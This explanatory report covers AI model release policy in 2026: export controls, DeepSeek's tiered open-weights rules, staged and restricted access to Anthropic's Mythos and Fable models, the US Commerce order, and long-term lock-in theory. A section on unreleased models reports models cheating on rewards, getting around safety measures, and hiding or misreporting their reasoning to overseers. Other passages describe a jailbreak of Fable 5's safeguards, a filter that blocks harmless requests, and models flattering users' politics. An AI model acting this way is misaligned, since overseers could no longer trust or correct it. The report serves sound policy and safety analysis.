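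In October, China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft sensibly exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, because nobody can stop the export of something foreigners have already downloaded. Future open-source exports of listed technologies would need only a simplified licence. Even that would let officials stop a release before it happens, so Beijing could more easily change its policy later without announcing a ban. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

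The companies have also become more cautious. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no sign that DeepSeek had tested its V3.2 model for safety before releasing it. On 3 December 2026 the company published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, which set conditions for releasing weights. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek repeated its commitment to open weights in the summary, but said it would first test every model it meant to publish, leaving out the safeguards that protect its own website and API. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control, and the result in each area places the model at one of three levels.

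| Level | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest existing open model | Passing the usual safety evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below the frontier | Analysis against fixed "red lines", strict safeguards, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee; staged release to be considered |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval, and analysis that leaves a recorded safety margin below the red lines |

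The L1 rule turns the timing argument into company policy, since releasing a model weaker than one people can already download doesn't make any capability available sooner. But the rule's limit rises whenever anyone releases a stronger open model. Suppose the strongest open model scores 60 on a test of hacking skill and the best closed model scores 80. DeepSeek then releases a model that scores 66, with its committee's approval. A later model that scores 65 would have needed the committee's approval before that release, but now counts as L1. Bengio and colleagues warn that risks can add up in this way over successive releases even when each addition looks acceptable. DeepSeek's red lines don't change as competitors' models improve, but L1 models aren't checked against them, so they could pass even if the strongest open model had already crossed a line.

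Outsiders would find it hard to check any of this. According to 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026), DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members from its own management and teams, and invites outside experts only when necessary. DeepSeek records the safety margin for L3 internally. By 4 December the policy had disappeared from the company's website, so 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) had to rely on copies saved by users. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy or may only be revising it.

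The DeepSeek document is stronger evidence of a change because other Chinese developers are also becoming more cautious. 观察者网 also reports that Alibaba and Tencent have announced steps to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models because of the risks of releasing weights. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in August. Companies that built their reputations on openness are beginning to decide on release model by model. No law required this change, so they could reverse it as easily as they made it.

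### The lock-in on the other side

Developers can also do lasting harm by withholding the weights of their best models, because customers will then depend on a few suppliers and may find it hard to regain their independence.

An organisation that runs its own copy of a model can keep using it for as long as it likes, and no supplier can raise the price, retire the model, change the data policy or close the account. A hospital can keep patients' records on its own computers, and a university in a poor country can adapt the model to a language that no American company thinks is worth serving. With a hosted model, all of this depends on the supplier's continued agreement. Being "locked into a single provider" is one of the main concerns in the July letter.

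The loss would also affect independent hosting companies, engineers who know how to run models, and tools for adapting them, because all of these depend on a steady supply of new open models. If the supply stopped, companies could keep using old models for a while, but they would gradually move to closed ones. The hosting companies would lose business and the engineers would take other jobs. To revive open models, someone would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars training one and then give it away when few people were still equipped to run it.

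Keeping weights closed would also hinder research. Many researchers who study how models work inside need the weights, because an API shows them only the answers. If only the companies can do this research, the public has to trust what they report. Thieves could also steal a company's closed weights, which would bring the dangers of an open release without its benefits.

The main reply, from Tse and colleagues, is that a developer can publish a closed model later but cannot close an open one. This seems to favour waiting, but the developer decides whether to publish later, and one with loyal paying customers may never have a reason to. People who have come to depend on the company may then find it very hard to reverse the decision to withhold the model, even though the company could do so easily.

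The strength of the entrenchment argument depends on how many models developers withhold. If they kept back one model in ten because it was good at designing pathogens, the other nine would be enough to sustain the hosting companies, the engineers and the pressure on closed suppliers' prices. Developers on OpenRouter took up open models quickly, within a single year, which suggests that a market can reopen quickly when good ones are available. The argument is strong against a ban on all open weights, or against testing so expensive that only the largest companies could afford it, but fairly weak against withholding particular models.

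Open weights don't give companies full independence. A company that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep it, but whether it gets an equally good successor depends on Moonshot and the Chinese government. Companies in many countries now rely on a few developers in one country to keep publishing. American open models are the obvious backup, which is presumably why the House chairs and the signatories both want more of them. Though six months behind, they are already a usable substitute for many tasks.

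### Releasing in stages

Several proposals are meant to keep the benefits of openness while delaying the publication of weights, which cannot be undone. Bengio and colleagues describe staged release, in which a developer gives a model to larger and larger groups. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

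Every step before the release of the weights is reversible. If the security partners had found that GLM-5.3 could break into banks, Z.AI could have stopped there, and the harm would have been limited to a few organisations it knew. Offering the model through an API then lets the developer see how a much larger group tries to misuse it.

But a developer cannot learn from API use what people would do with a copy whose safeguards they had removed. It has to test that separately, by training its own model to misbehave and measuring how dangerous it becomes. OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models and reported that the altered versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. Such tests give only a lower limit on the danger, because outsiders may later find better methods and models are getting better at detecting tests.

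Tse and colleagues, of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, sort models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if someone strips out the safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should release the model in stages, or limit access to vetted researchers or particular uses. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. They recommend lower limits for open models than for closed ones, because the same ability is more dangerous when nobody can monitor its use. Z.AI's business involves publishing weights, so its support for a scheme that would limit its own releases gives the scheme some credibility, but the company also has an interest in open release remaining the norm.

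They also make the limits depend on how well society can cope. A model that finds flaws in banking software becomes less dangerous as banks repair those flaws, so a developer could withhold it now and publish it when defenders have caught up. The gap could help set the date. If the maker of a closed model published its weights after seven months, an open model with similar hacking skills would probably already exist, so the release would not make those skills available much sooner. Customers would then know that they could eventually run the model themselves. The company would lose some sales of its older model, and it would have to withhold any model with a dangerous skill that open models still lacked.

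Controlled download is another intermediate step, in which the developer sends the weights only to organisations it has approved. They can inspect the model and run it on their own computers, which an API does not allow. But the developer has to trust each of them to keep the weights secure, because a single leak has the same effect as publishing. If it approves 100 organisations and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking the weights within a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 63 percent.

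## Restricted access to the strongest models

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can give approved customers access to it without trusting them to guard the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this with their strongest models in 2026, and the US government had a say in which customers got access.

### Who gets in, and who decides

In April 2026 Anthropic said it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It did not plan to release the model generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan, and more than 40 other organisations got access to look for flaws in their own and open-source software. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)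 announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries. Anthropic chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

In October Anthropic opened applications to security professionals generally. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access. Individuals and organisations can apply for the lowest, which covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The second is for organisations that carry out authorised test attacks, with up to 75 users each. The third, for testing systems such as power grids, allows 25 users, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant. Free accounts don't qualify for any level.

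According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic may refuse an organisation based on what it does, whether Anthropic can confirm its identity, and whether the law where it operates could force it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic again makes the decision.

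Everyone else can buy Claude Fable, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. Ordinary customers therefore seem to lose little outside cybersecurity and biology.

OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. About 20 companies got the preview, all with the government's approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI proposed the companies and officials gave feedback, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. This resembled a staged release of weights, except that OpenAI never planned to publish the weights. The restrictions ended on 8 July, after the Commerce Department's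 Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)).

| Restriction | Example in 2026 | Who decided | Ground given | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved users only | Claude Mythos models | Anthropic, with US officials reviewing the top level | Misuse in hacking and biology | Continues, with more users |
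| Limited first release | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Hacking ability | Ended after 12 days |
| Nationality rule | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | National security | Ended after 18 days |
| Internal use only | Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI | The companies | Difficulty of controlling the models | Employees disagree about it |

Companies also restrict access by price alone. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Pro only to business customers and to subscribers who pay $100 a month or more.

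### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, the Commerce Department sent it a letter using export controls, the rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from both models. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept working.

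The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

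Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the order did not keep a dangerous skill out of foreign hands, because anyone could get the same result from Kimi, a Chinese model. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, although it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. The Commerce Department never published its reasoning.

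On 26 June the department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and some government agencies, but kept Fable 5 offline (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). It lifted the rest of the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that in exchange Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, help write standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, and computing power for government tests.

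The product was slightly worse when users regained access. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but the filter also blocked more of the harmless requests people make during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

### Whether the precedent can be reversed

The Commerce Department could undo its order with an announcement, but the episode had longer-lasting effects. Before June, few people in the industry had reason to think that Washington could shut off a commercial AI model over a weekend. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. When Lutnick announced that it was over, he described working with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's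 Fable 5* (2026), although no law required the government to approve the model.

OpenAI accepted restrictions on GPT-5.6 while the Anthropic order was still in force. Officials had asked for them because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, a source told Axios for *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI called its decision voluntary, and it might have agreed even without the Anthropic order, since it was already consulting the government before then. But it had just seen a competitor become subject to an order. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default".

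An executive order of 2 June asked agencies to design a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the resulting practice an "informal" licensing regime. Critics complain that the practice has no published criteria and no appeal process, so a company refused permission cannot show that officials broke a rule.

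This informality makes the practice easier to drop, because a new administration could stop asking without a legislature having to repeal anything. On its first day in office, the Trump administration cancelled a Biden-era requirement to report safety tests. But OpenAI and Anthropic both want something more permanent. OpenAI asked for a repeatable process, and Anthropic wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases under transparent rules. Such a law would answer the critics, but the people who benefited from it would defend it against repeal.

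The next nationality rule might also last longer than the first. In June Anthropic had to cut off American customers as well as foreign ones, and the Americans had good reason to complain to Washington. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners. Americans would hardly notice, and foreigners have much less influence over the Commerce Department. Each company would be sensible to prepare this way, but if many did, the government could more easily keep the rule in place.

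### What restriction buys, and who pays for it

Restricting access to a model that is good at hacking gives defenders time to repair software before attackers get the same tool. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime costs the world around $500 billion a year. If a three-month head start prevented 1 percent of the cost during those months, it would save $1.25 billion, more than ten times the $100 million in free use that Anthropic offered its partners. Restricting access also lets the developer keep the powers over users that it would lose by publishing the weights.

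The head start can be short. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. By the end of that month, OpenAI had a model that was competitive with Mythos Preview on a hacking test and used about a third as many output tokens. OpenAI released it with safeguards, so defenders kept some of their advantage. But one company's caution gives them little extra time unless its competitors are also cautious. This is the best argument for having a government set the rule, whatever one thinks of the government's actions in June.

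The obvious objection to restricting access is that it is unfair. In June about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would probably need the most advanced tools. A hospital outside the programme has to wait for its software suppliers to find and fix the flaws. A defender in a country that the US government distrusts may wait much longer. The programme did extend beyond American companies, as the Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had received access (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026)).

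Restriction can also distort competition, most clearly among security companies. Anthropic sells its own tool, Claude Security, which scans a customer's code, suggests repairs and now runs on Mythos 5.2. A security firm that wants to sell products built on the same model needs Anthropic's approval for each product, and so far Anthropic accepts only those whose customers cannot direct the model themselves. This has a real safety purpose, because a customer who could direct the model might use it to attack someone. But it also means Anthropic decides what its competitors may sell. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be the ideal home for this work in the medium term, which would remove much of the conflict of interest.

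### How a head start compounds

Suppose two firms each sell $100 million of goods a year. One has exclusive use of a strong model and grows by 10 percent, while its rival grows by 2 percent. After a year they sell $110 million and $102 million, so the first is about 8 percent ahead. If the rival then gets the same model and both grow by 10 percent, they sell $121 million and $112.2 million the next year. The gap has grown from $8 million to $8.8 million, but the first firm is still about 8 percent ahead.

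Most exclusive periods in 2026 were much shorter than a year. At the same growth rates, the 12 days that 20 companies had GPT-5.6 to themselves would give them a lead of about a quarter of one percent. The six months between the launch of Project Glasswing and the wider programme in October would give a lead of about 4 percent, still too small to decide a market.

The lead keeps growing if early access also helps a firm get the next model first. If the first firm stayed a model ahead and the growth rates never changed, it would be 46 percent larger than its rival after five years and more than twice as large after ten. If the rival instead got each model a year late and grew 6 percent a year as a result, the first firm would still be about 45 percent larger after ten years.

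Access to Mythos already carries over to some extent. Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into the top level of its October programme without making them reapply, while new applicants must pass a joint review by Anthropic and the US government that has no set deadline. The partners also have months of experience with the model and a record of using it responsibly, which must help in any later review.

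Companies that get access later benefit from much lower prices. Anthropic set Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the free credits ran out. Mythos 5.2, a stronger model, starts at $8 and $40, so a company that waited seven months could do the same work for 68 percent less. Early partners could still do better overall if they had used the time to win customers who find it hard to switch, as security customers often do.

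### Access tiers by capability

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain propose replacing these separate arrangements with a general scheme in which access to a system narrows as its capability and potential for harm rise. The first tier, for learning, consists of deliberately limited models that anyone can use anonymously and whose weights developers can publish. The second, for research and business, has stronger models, and users register and identify themselves as capability rises. The third contains models at or near the frontier. Only vetted organisations can use these, every use is recorded, and the weights are not public.

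Four factors determine a system's tier: what it can do, how independently it acts, how dangerous its field is, and its purpose together with its safety record. The system goes in the highest tier that any factor indicates, so a developer cannot get a frontier model into the first tier by calling it educational. Toh and Jain would prefer independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, to set the tiers. They think developers would act quickly but without verification, while legislatures would have authority but act slowly.

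Under the rule on independence, a system that works for long periods with authority to act on its own moves towards the third tier, even if its abilities alone would put it in the second. Coding agents already work this way, and people use them on $20 plans. If applied strictly, the rule would immediately take these tools from people who depend on them, and those people would resist, as AOL's customers would have resisted a return to hourly charges.

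The boundary of the third tier also needs a date or a fixed test. If "near the frontier" means near the best current model, systems drop to a lower tier as better ones appear, as they can under DeepSeek's policy. If it means a fixed level of ability, the third tier will eventually hold most useful models, and firms will need vetting to buy ordinary software. A fixed test of dangerous skills, which evaluators revise as defences improve, would largely avoid both problems. It would also leave a strong model available to everyone if its dangerous abilities could be blocked, as Anthropic tries to do with Fable.

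### Models that never leave the company

Access is narrowest when only the developer's own staff can use a model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described models far more powerful than anything the two companies sell. The models proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe that their companies can release the models safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

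Researchers gave Mills two technical reasons. First, developers train models by rewarding success at tasks, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety measures. Second, researchers used to rely on reading a model's written reasoning, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide it or write a misleading version for the people checking. One researcher expects that models smarter than their makers "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

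Keeping one of the strongest models inside the company prevents outsiders from misusing it, but doesn't stop the model from misbehaving on its own. According to Mills, unreleased models were behind some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the hacking of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

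A laboratory's advantage also compounds most easily when the laboratory uses its strongest model internally, because that model can help develop the next one. Suppose private models cut the time a laboratory needs to develop each successor from 12 months to 10. After five generations, it would be 10 months ahead of a rival that started at the same point and still needed 12. The rival could catch up by building a similar private model, but it could not buy one. Customers would also find it hard to tell how far behind they were, because published comparisons cover only models on sale. Whether such a lead could cause a lasting concentration of power depends on much more than access.

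A company that kept its best model to itself could still sell what the model produces. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Anyone can read the proof without access to the model. In medicine or engineering, however, a company could sell the results one at a time and choose the buyers, and it might end up competing with drug companies that now pay it for tokens.

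The checks Washington obtained in June would not reliably cover this case. Anthropic promised officials early access so that they could test a model before its broad release, and the June executive order also counts its 30 days back from release. Neither arrangement clearly sets a test date for a model that is never released. Tying the test to the model's first internal use would close that gap, and a company could agree to this without waiting for Congress.

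## Could a commercial default shape the long-term future?

A laboratory that kept its best model to itself might stay ten months ahead of its rivals. But philosophers who study lock-in ask whether something people do this century could still shape civilisation thousands or millions of years from now, and some think it could.

### What would have to last

The strongest sense of "lock-in" comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, a paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. By their definition, as given in MacAskill's essay for Forethought, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if there was real uncertainty about its long-run outcome beforehand and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards.

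Suppose that four ways of funding AI each have a 25 percent chance of being the normal one in a thousand years. A company's decision today would lock in a great deal if it raised one of those chances to 95 percent, but nothing if it raised it only to 26 percent.

Under this definition, something can be locked in even if it would not be expensive to change, unlike Spain's railway gauge, which would cost billions to replace. The definition covers a ruler who could change course at no cost but never wants to. It also doesn't require things to stay the same. If the United States rather than China came to dominate the world after the invention of superhuman AI, the long-run future could depend on which country had won even if American government changed completely over the following centuries.

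MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", and the $20 subscription meets only the first of his three conditions for it. The price could easily have been different, since OpenAI nearly chose a higher one. But it is unlikely to last for much of civilisation's lifetime, and nobody could say whether a starting price of $25 would have made civilisation better or worse.

### The wash-out objection

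Most effects of most decisions fade, or mix with so many others that nobody could have predicted the result. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney lists four conditions that a deliberate attempt to improve the far future must meet to avoid this. The state it aims at must be better than the alternative, and someone must be able to make that state more likely. The state must last once it exists, and the alternative must be one that would also have lasted if nobody had acted.

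A commercial default shapes the long-term future only if things would not have turned out the same way without it, which is a hard requirement to meet. If OpenAI had refused to put ads in ChatGPT in 2026, it might have added them a year later, or a rival might have made advertising normal without it. The refusal would then have made a difference for about a year.

Tarsney's model assumes that some outside event may cancel an intervention's effect, with the same probability every year in the far future, according to a *Paper summary* on the Effective Altruism Forum. If that probability is 1 percent, an effect lasts about 100 years on average and has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving for 1,000 years.

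Effects also become harder to foresee the further ahead we look. *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"* (Webb 2021) models someone choosing between short-term and long-term projects using signals that get noisier over longer horizons. If the noise grows fast enough, the near-term consequences should decide the choice. Tarsney cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experts did little better than chance at answering political and economic questions about five years ahead.

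Tarsney finds that long-term projects do well in his models if one simply multiplies each outcome's value by its probability, but on some plausible assumptions nearly all of their expected value comes from tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

### How AI could end the causes of change

MacAskill grants that almost everything in history has kept changing, but he compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but still ends with the ball in one slot. He argues that change has continued because people die, cannot fix the values of their successors, and face constant disruption from inventions, rivals, rebellions and disasters. Advanced AI could remove each of these causes.

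MacAskill's main mechanism is an institution that AI enforces. A country or alliance that dominated the world and wanted to keep its constitution forever could build an AGI to enforce it, and give the AGI control of the machines that do the work of police and soldiers. It could store copies of the AGI in several places in case someone destroyed one, and periodically load the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. He compares this to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of the Supreme Court.

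Long-lived minds would remove another limit on power. Digital minds need not age and can copy themselves, so a dictator who could upload his mind might fill the government and the army with copies of himself. Most new minds would probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, so rulers could also design later generations to like their government, and such a population would not need watching. Even without a dictator, a society that could choose its children's values might make the morality of its own time permanent.

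Concentrated power would remove outside competitors. MacAskill thinks a lasting military advantage for defenders could have a similar effect without a single ruler, especially if groups settled star systems that nobody else could conquer. Whichever group had the most power when settlement began might keep its share indefinitely.

These mechanisms do not all have to exist at the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which a government secures its power for 10 years, uses those years to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. If each step has a 95 percent chance of success, the government has about a 60 percent chance of completing ten steps, which would keep it in power for 10,230 years. With the constant yearly risk in the earlier example, it would have almost no chance. The argument therefore requires the yearly risk of losing power to fall by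 about half at each step, which no past government has managed for long.

If escape velocity is possible, the decisive moment could come before any AI-enforced institutions exist. MacAskill suggests that the American Founders might turn out to have shaped the far future, if the United States builds the first lasting ones on the Founders' principles.

MacAskill considers these arguments likely enough to act on, but not certain. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he estimates a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will start within ten years. A reader replied that several long-lasting powers with conflicting values might keep fighting, so that something like natural selection would keep changing the outcome. A permanent advantage for defenders would answer this objection, but MacAskill concedes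 that every such advantage in the past was temporary. Holden Karnofsky has made a similar case about this century. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, he identified lock-in as a weak point in his case and called his own discussion "pretty hand-wavy".

Prices, subscriptions and access rules are not among MacAskill's mechanisms. A commercial default could affect the very long run only by helping to decide who holds power, or which values prevail, when one of those mechanisms takes effect. Every step between the default and that outcome would have to happen. Five independent steps that were each 60 percent likely, for example, would all happen about 8 percent of the time.

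### From restricted access to lasting power

Restricted access is the default closest to MacAskill's list, because it bears directly on concentration of power. The argument is that if companies and governments limit the strongest models to a few users and the limits become permanent, the gap between those users and everyone else could grow very large. Those users could then use their advantage to gain political or military control, and use AI to keep it.

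Restricted access to AI systems could become permanent for respectable reasons. Leicht's *Cut Off* describes how a staged release that begins with defenders, as Mythos's did, can become a general rule once the US government notices that such restrictions also serve the national interest.

So far commercial pressure has worked against limiting new models to a few approved customers. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball's argument that developers earn their margins in the few months after a release, and that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve 100 approved companies. *Model access for third parties*, a LessWrong post from around the end of June 2026, called it plausible that the current generation of models would be the last to go on wide sale. By November both Anthropic and OpenAI were selling stronger models.

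The same post gives the best reason not to be too reassured by the short delays of 2026. It uses the AI Futures model's forecasts of how much AI will speed up software research to compare people who have the newest AI model with people who get it later.

| Forecast date | Newest model | Three months behind | Six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | about 2 times | about 1.5 times |
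| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 3.3 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 9 times |

A three-month delay would leave outsiders working at about 70 percent of the insiders' speed in June 2028 and 5 percent in May 2029. These figures are guesses about a kind of progress nobody has seen, and the writer expects them to overstate the gap, because most outsiders' work will speed up less than software research. Still, a delay that hardly matters now could matter enormously if progress accelerated, even if the access rule stayed the same.

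The weakest step is from a technical lead to political control. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a model like Mythos makes some kinds of coup more plausible because it lets a smaller and less expert group attack important digital infrastructure. The group would still have to defeat a state that had an army and help from other laboratories a few months behind. A state can also act against a laboratory directly, as in June 2026, when a single letter from the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off its two best models.

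A government seems more likely than a company to gain too much power through AI, because it already commands the police and the army. If its officials also decided who else could use the best AI, they would need fewer further steps than any company to concentrate power.

Access rules also affect who can notice such a concentration. Outside evaluators need access to strong models, both to test them and to keep up with work inside the companies. According to commenters on the LessWrong post, OpenAI gave the evaluator METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards, while Apollo, another evaluator, could use Fable only with filters that block some AI research.

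Restricting access might even spread power between countries. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries worried about losing access to American models may turn to Chinese ones. AI power would then have two centres, so it would still be concentrated.

### From advertising to what assistants do

A funding model could matter in the long run if it shaped the values of AI systems or of the people who rely on them. A company paid for clicks has a reason to train its assistant to get users to click. Such an assistant might change what its users want, and those new wants, or the assistant's behavior, might become built into lasting institutions.

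*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) calls the danger for users "value collapse", a drift away from the many things people care about towards thin goals that are easy to optimise. Someone who wants to cook for friends, for example, might end up mostly collecting kitchen equipment. The paper presents this as a risk with any assistant that people consult every day, with or without advertising.

A simulation gives some reason to think developers' choices could have lasting effects. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds a set of developer-written values to a model of a changing population. The values pulled the simulated people steadily towards the centre and made subcultures less distinct, even when people had little influence on one another. The researchers regard the effect on real societies as an open question.

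Advertising is not yet a strong influence on OpenAI's choices. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the company's total annualised revenue at roughly $70 billion, so the $3 billion from ads is about 4 percent of it. Business customers, who provide much of the rest, would object to a model that steered their staff towards an advertiser. Companies that earn most of their revenue from advertising have a stronger incentive to steer users this way.

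Subscriptions can also reward an assistant for pleasing people. La Banca (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* that researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil tested 21 language models and found that all of them shifted towards a user's political views once they had information about those views. Training a model to win users' approval could produce this shift without any advertiser, so removing ads would not necessarily prevent it.

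The weakest step in the argument is the one from a consumer product to a lasting institution. Ads appear on free and cheap plans, whose models OpenAI replaces within months. A government that wanted an AI to enforce its constitution would order a different system and specify its goals. The ads would affect that system only if training on free users' conversations had changed a model's behavior and the developer then used that model for both products. This is possible, since many companies train on those conversations by default, but nobody has shown that behavior learned from advertising would carry over.

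### From a few assistants to fewer beliefs

If a billion people ask a handful of assistants for advice, and the assistants learn from what those people write, opinions might become less diverse without anyone intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) tested this idea with a mathematical model, a simulation and real chat logs.

In the mathematical model, one AI and many users try to estimate the same unknown number. In every round, each user takes a measurement, tells the AI what they now believe, and receives the AI's combined view. Nobody corrects for the influence of users' own beliefs on that view, so each user treats their own opinion as independent evidence when it comes back and becomes more confident. The AI then learns from that extra confidence.

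Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much weight as one's own. N is the number of participants, including the AI. A unit of confidence leaves the AI, reaches N − 1 users, and comes back multiplied by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this product is at most 1, everyone eventually reaches the true number. If it is more than 1, the echo grows every round until it outweighs new measurements, and the whole group becomes certain of a wrong number. With 100 users and both weights at 0.08, the product is 100 × 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64, so the group reaches the true number. Raising both weights to 0.12 makes it 1.44, so the group becomes certain of a wrong one.

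A billion users may not be enough to pass the threshold, because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people give each voice less weight as the group gets larger. If the AI simply averaged its users, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would shrink to λ₂, so the group would go wrong only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. If an assistant learned from just one person, the pair would go wrong only if at least one of them trusted the other more than itself. The model also leaves out friends, newspapers, fact-checkers and anything the AI discovers for itself, all of which make the group less likely to go wrong.

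In Qiu and colleagues' simulation, 100 agents consulted an "authority" that saw all their beliefs and gave them a summary. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Nano played both the agents and the authority. On all four topics, which came from a Reddit debating forum, the agents' opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. For example, the average on whether people will remember the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

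The chat logs are the only part that involves real people. They cover a year of conversations between 167,062 users and various versions of GPT. Qiu and colleagues measured how widely users' messages ranged over moral, political and religious ideas. The range narrowed over the year with GPT-4 but widened with GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of the three version changes they could study. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after an update, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They do not know what caused the drops and call the evidence preliminary. People's questions are also an imperfect guide to their beliefs, since two users can ask about the same tax and hold opposite views on it.

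The weakest step is inferring how people would behave from how simulated agents behave. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026), the result depended on which model played the people. Agents played by Meta's Llama mostly drifted towards agreement, while agents played by Google's Gemma stayed split between two extremes throughout. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that humans changed their beliefs less than the models imitating them.

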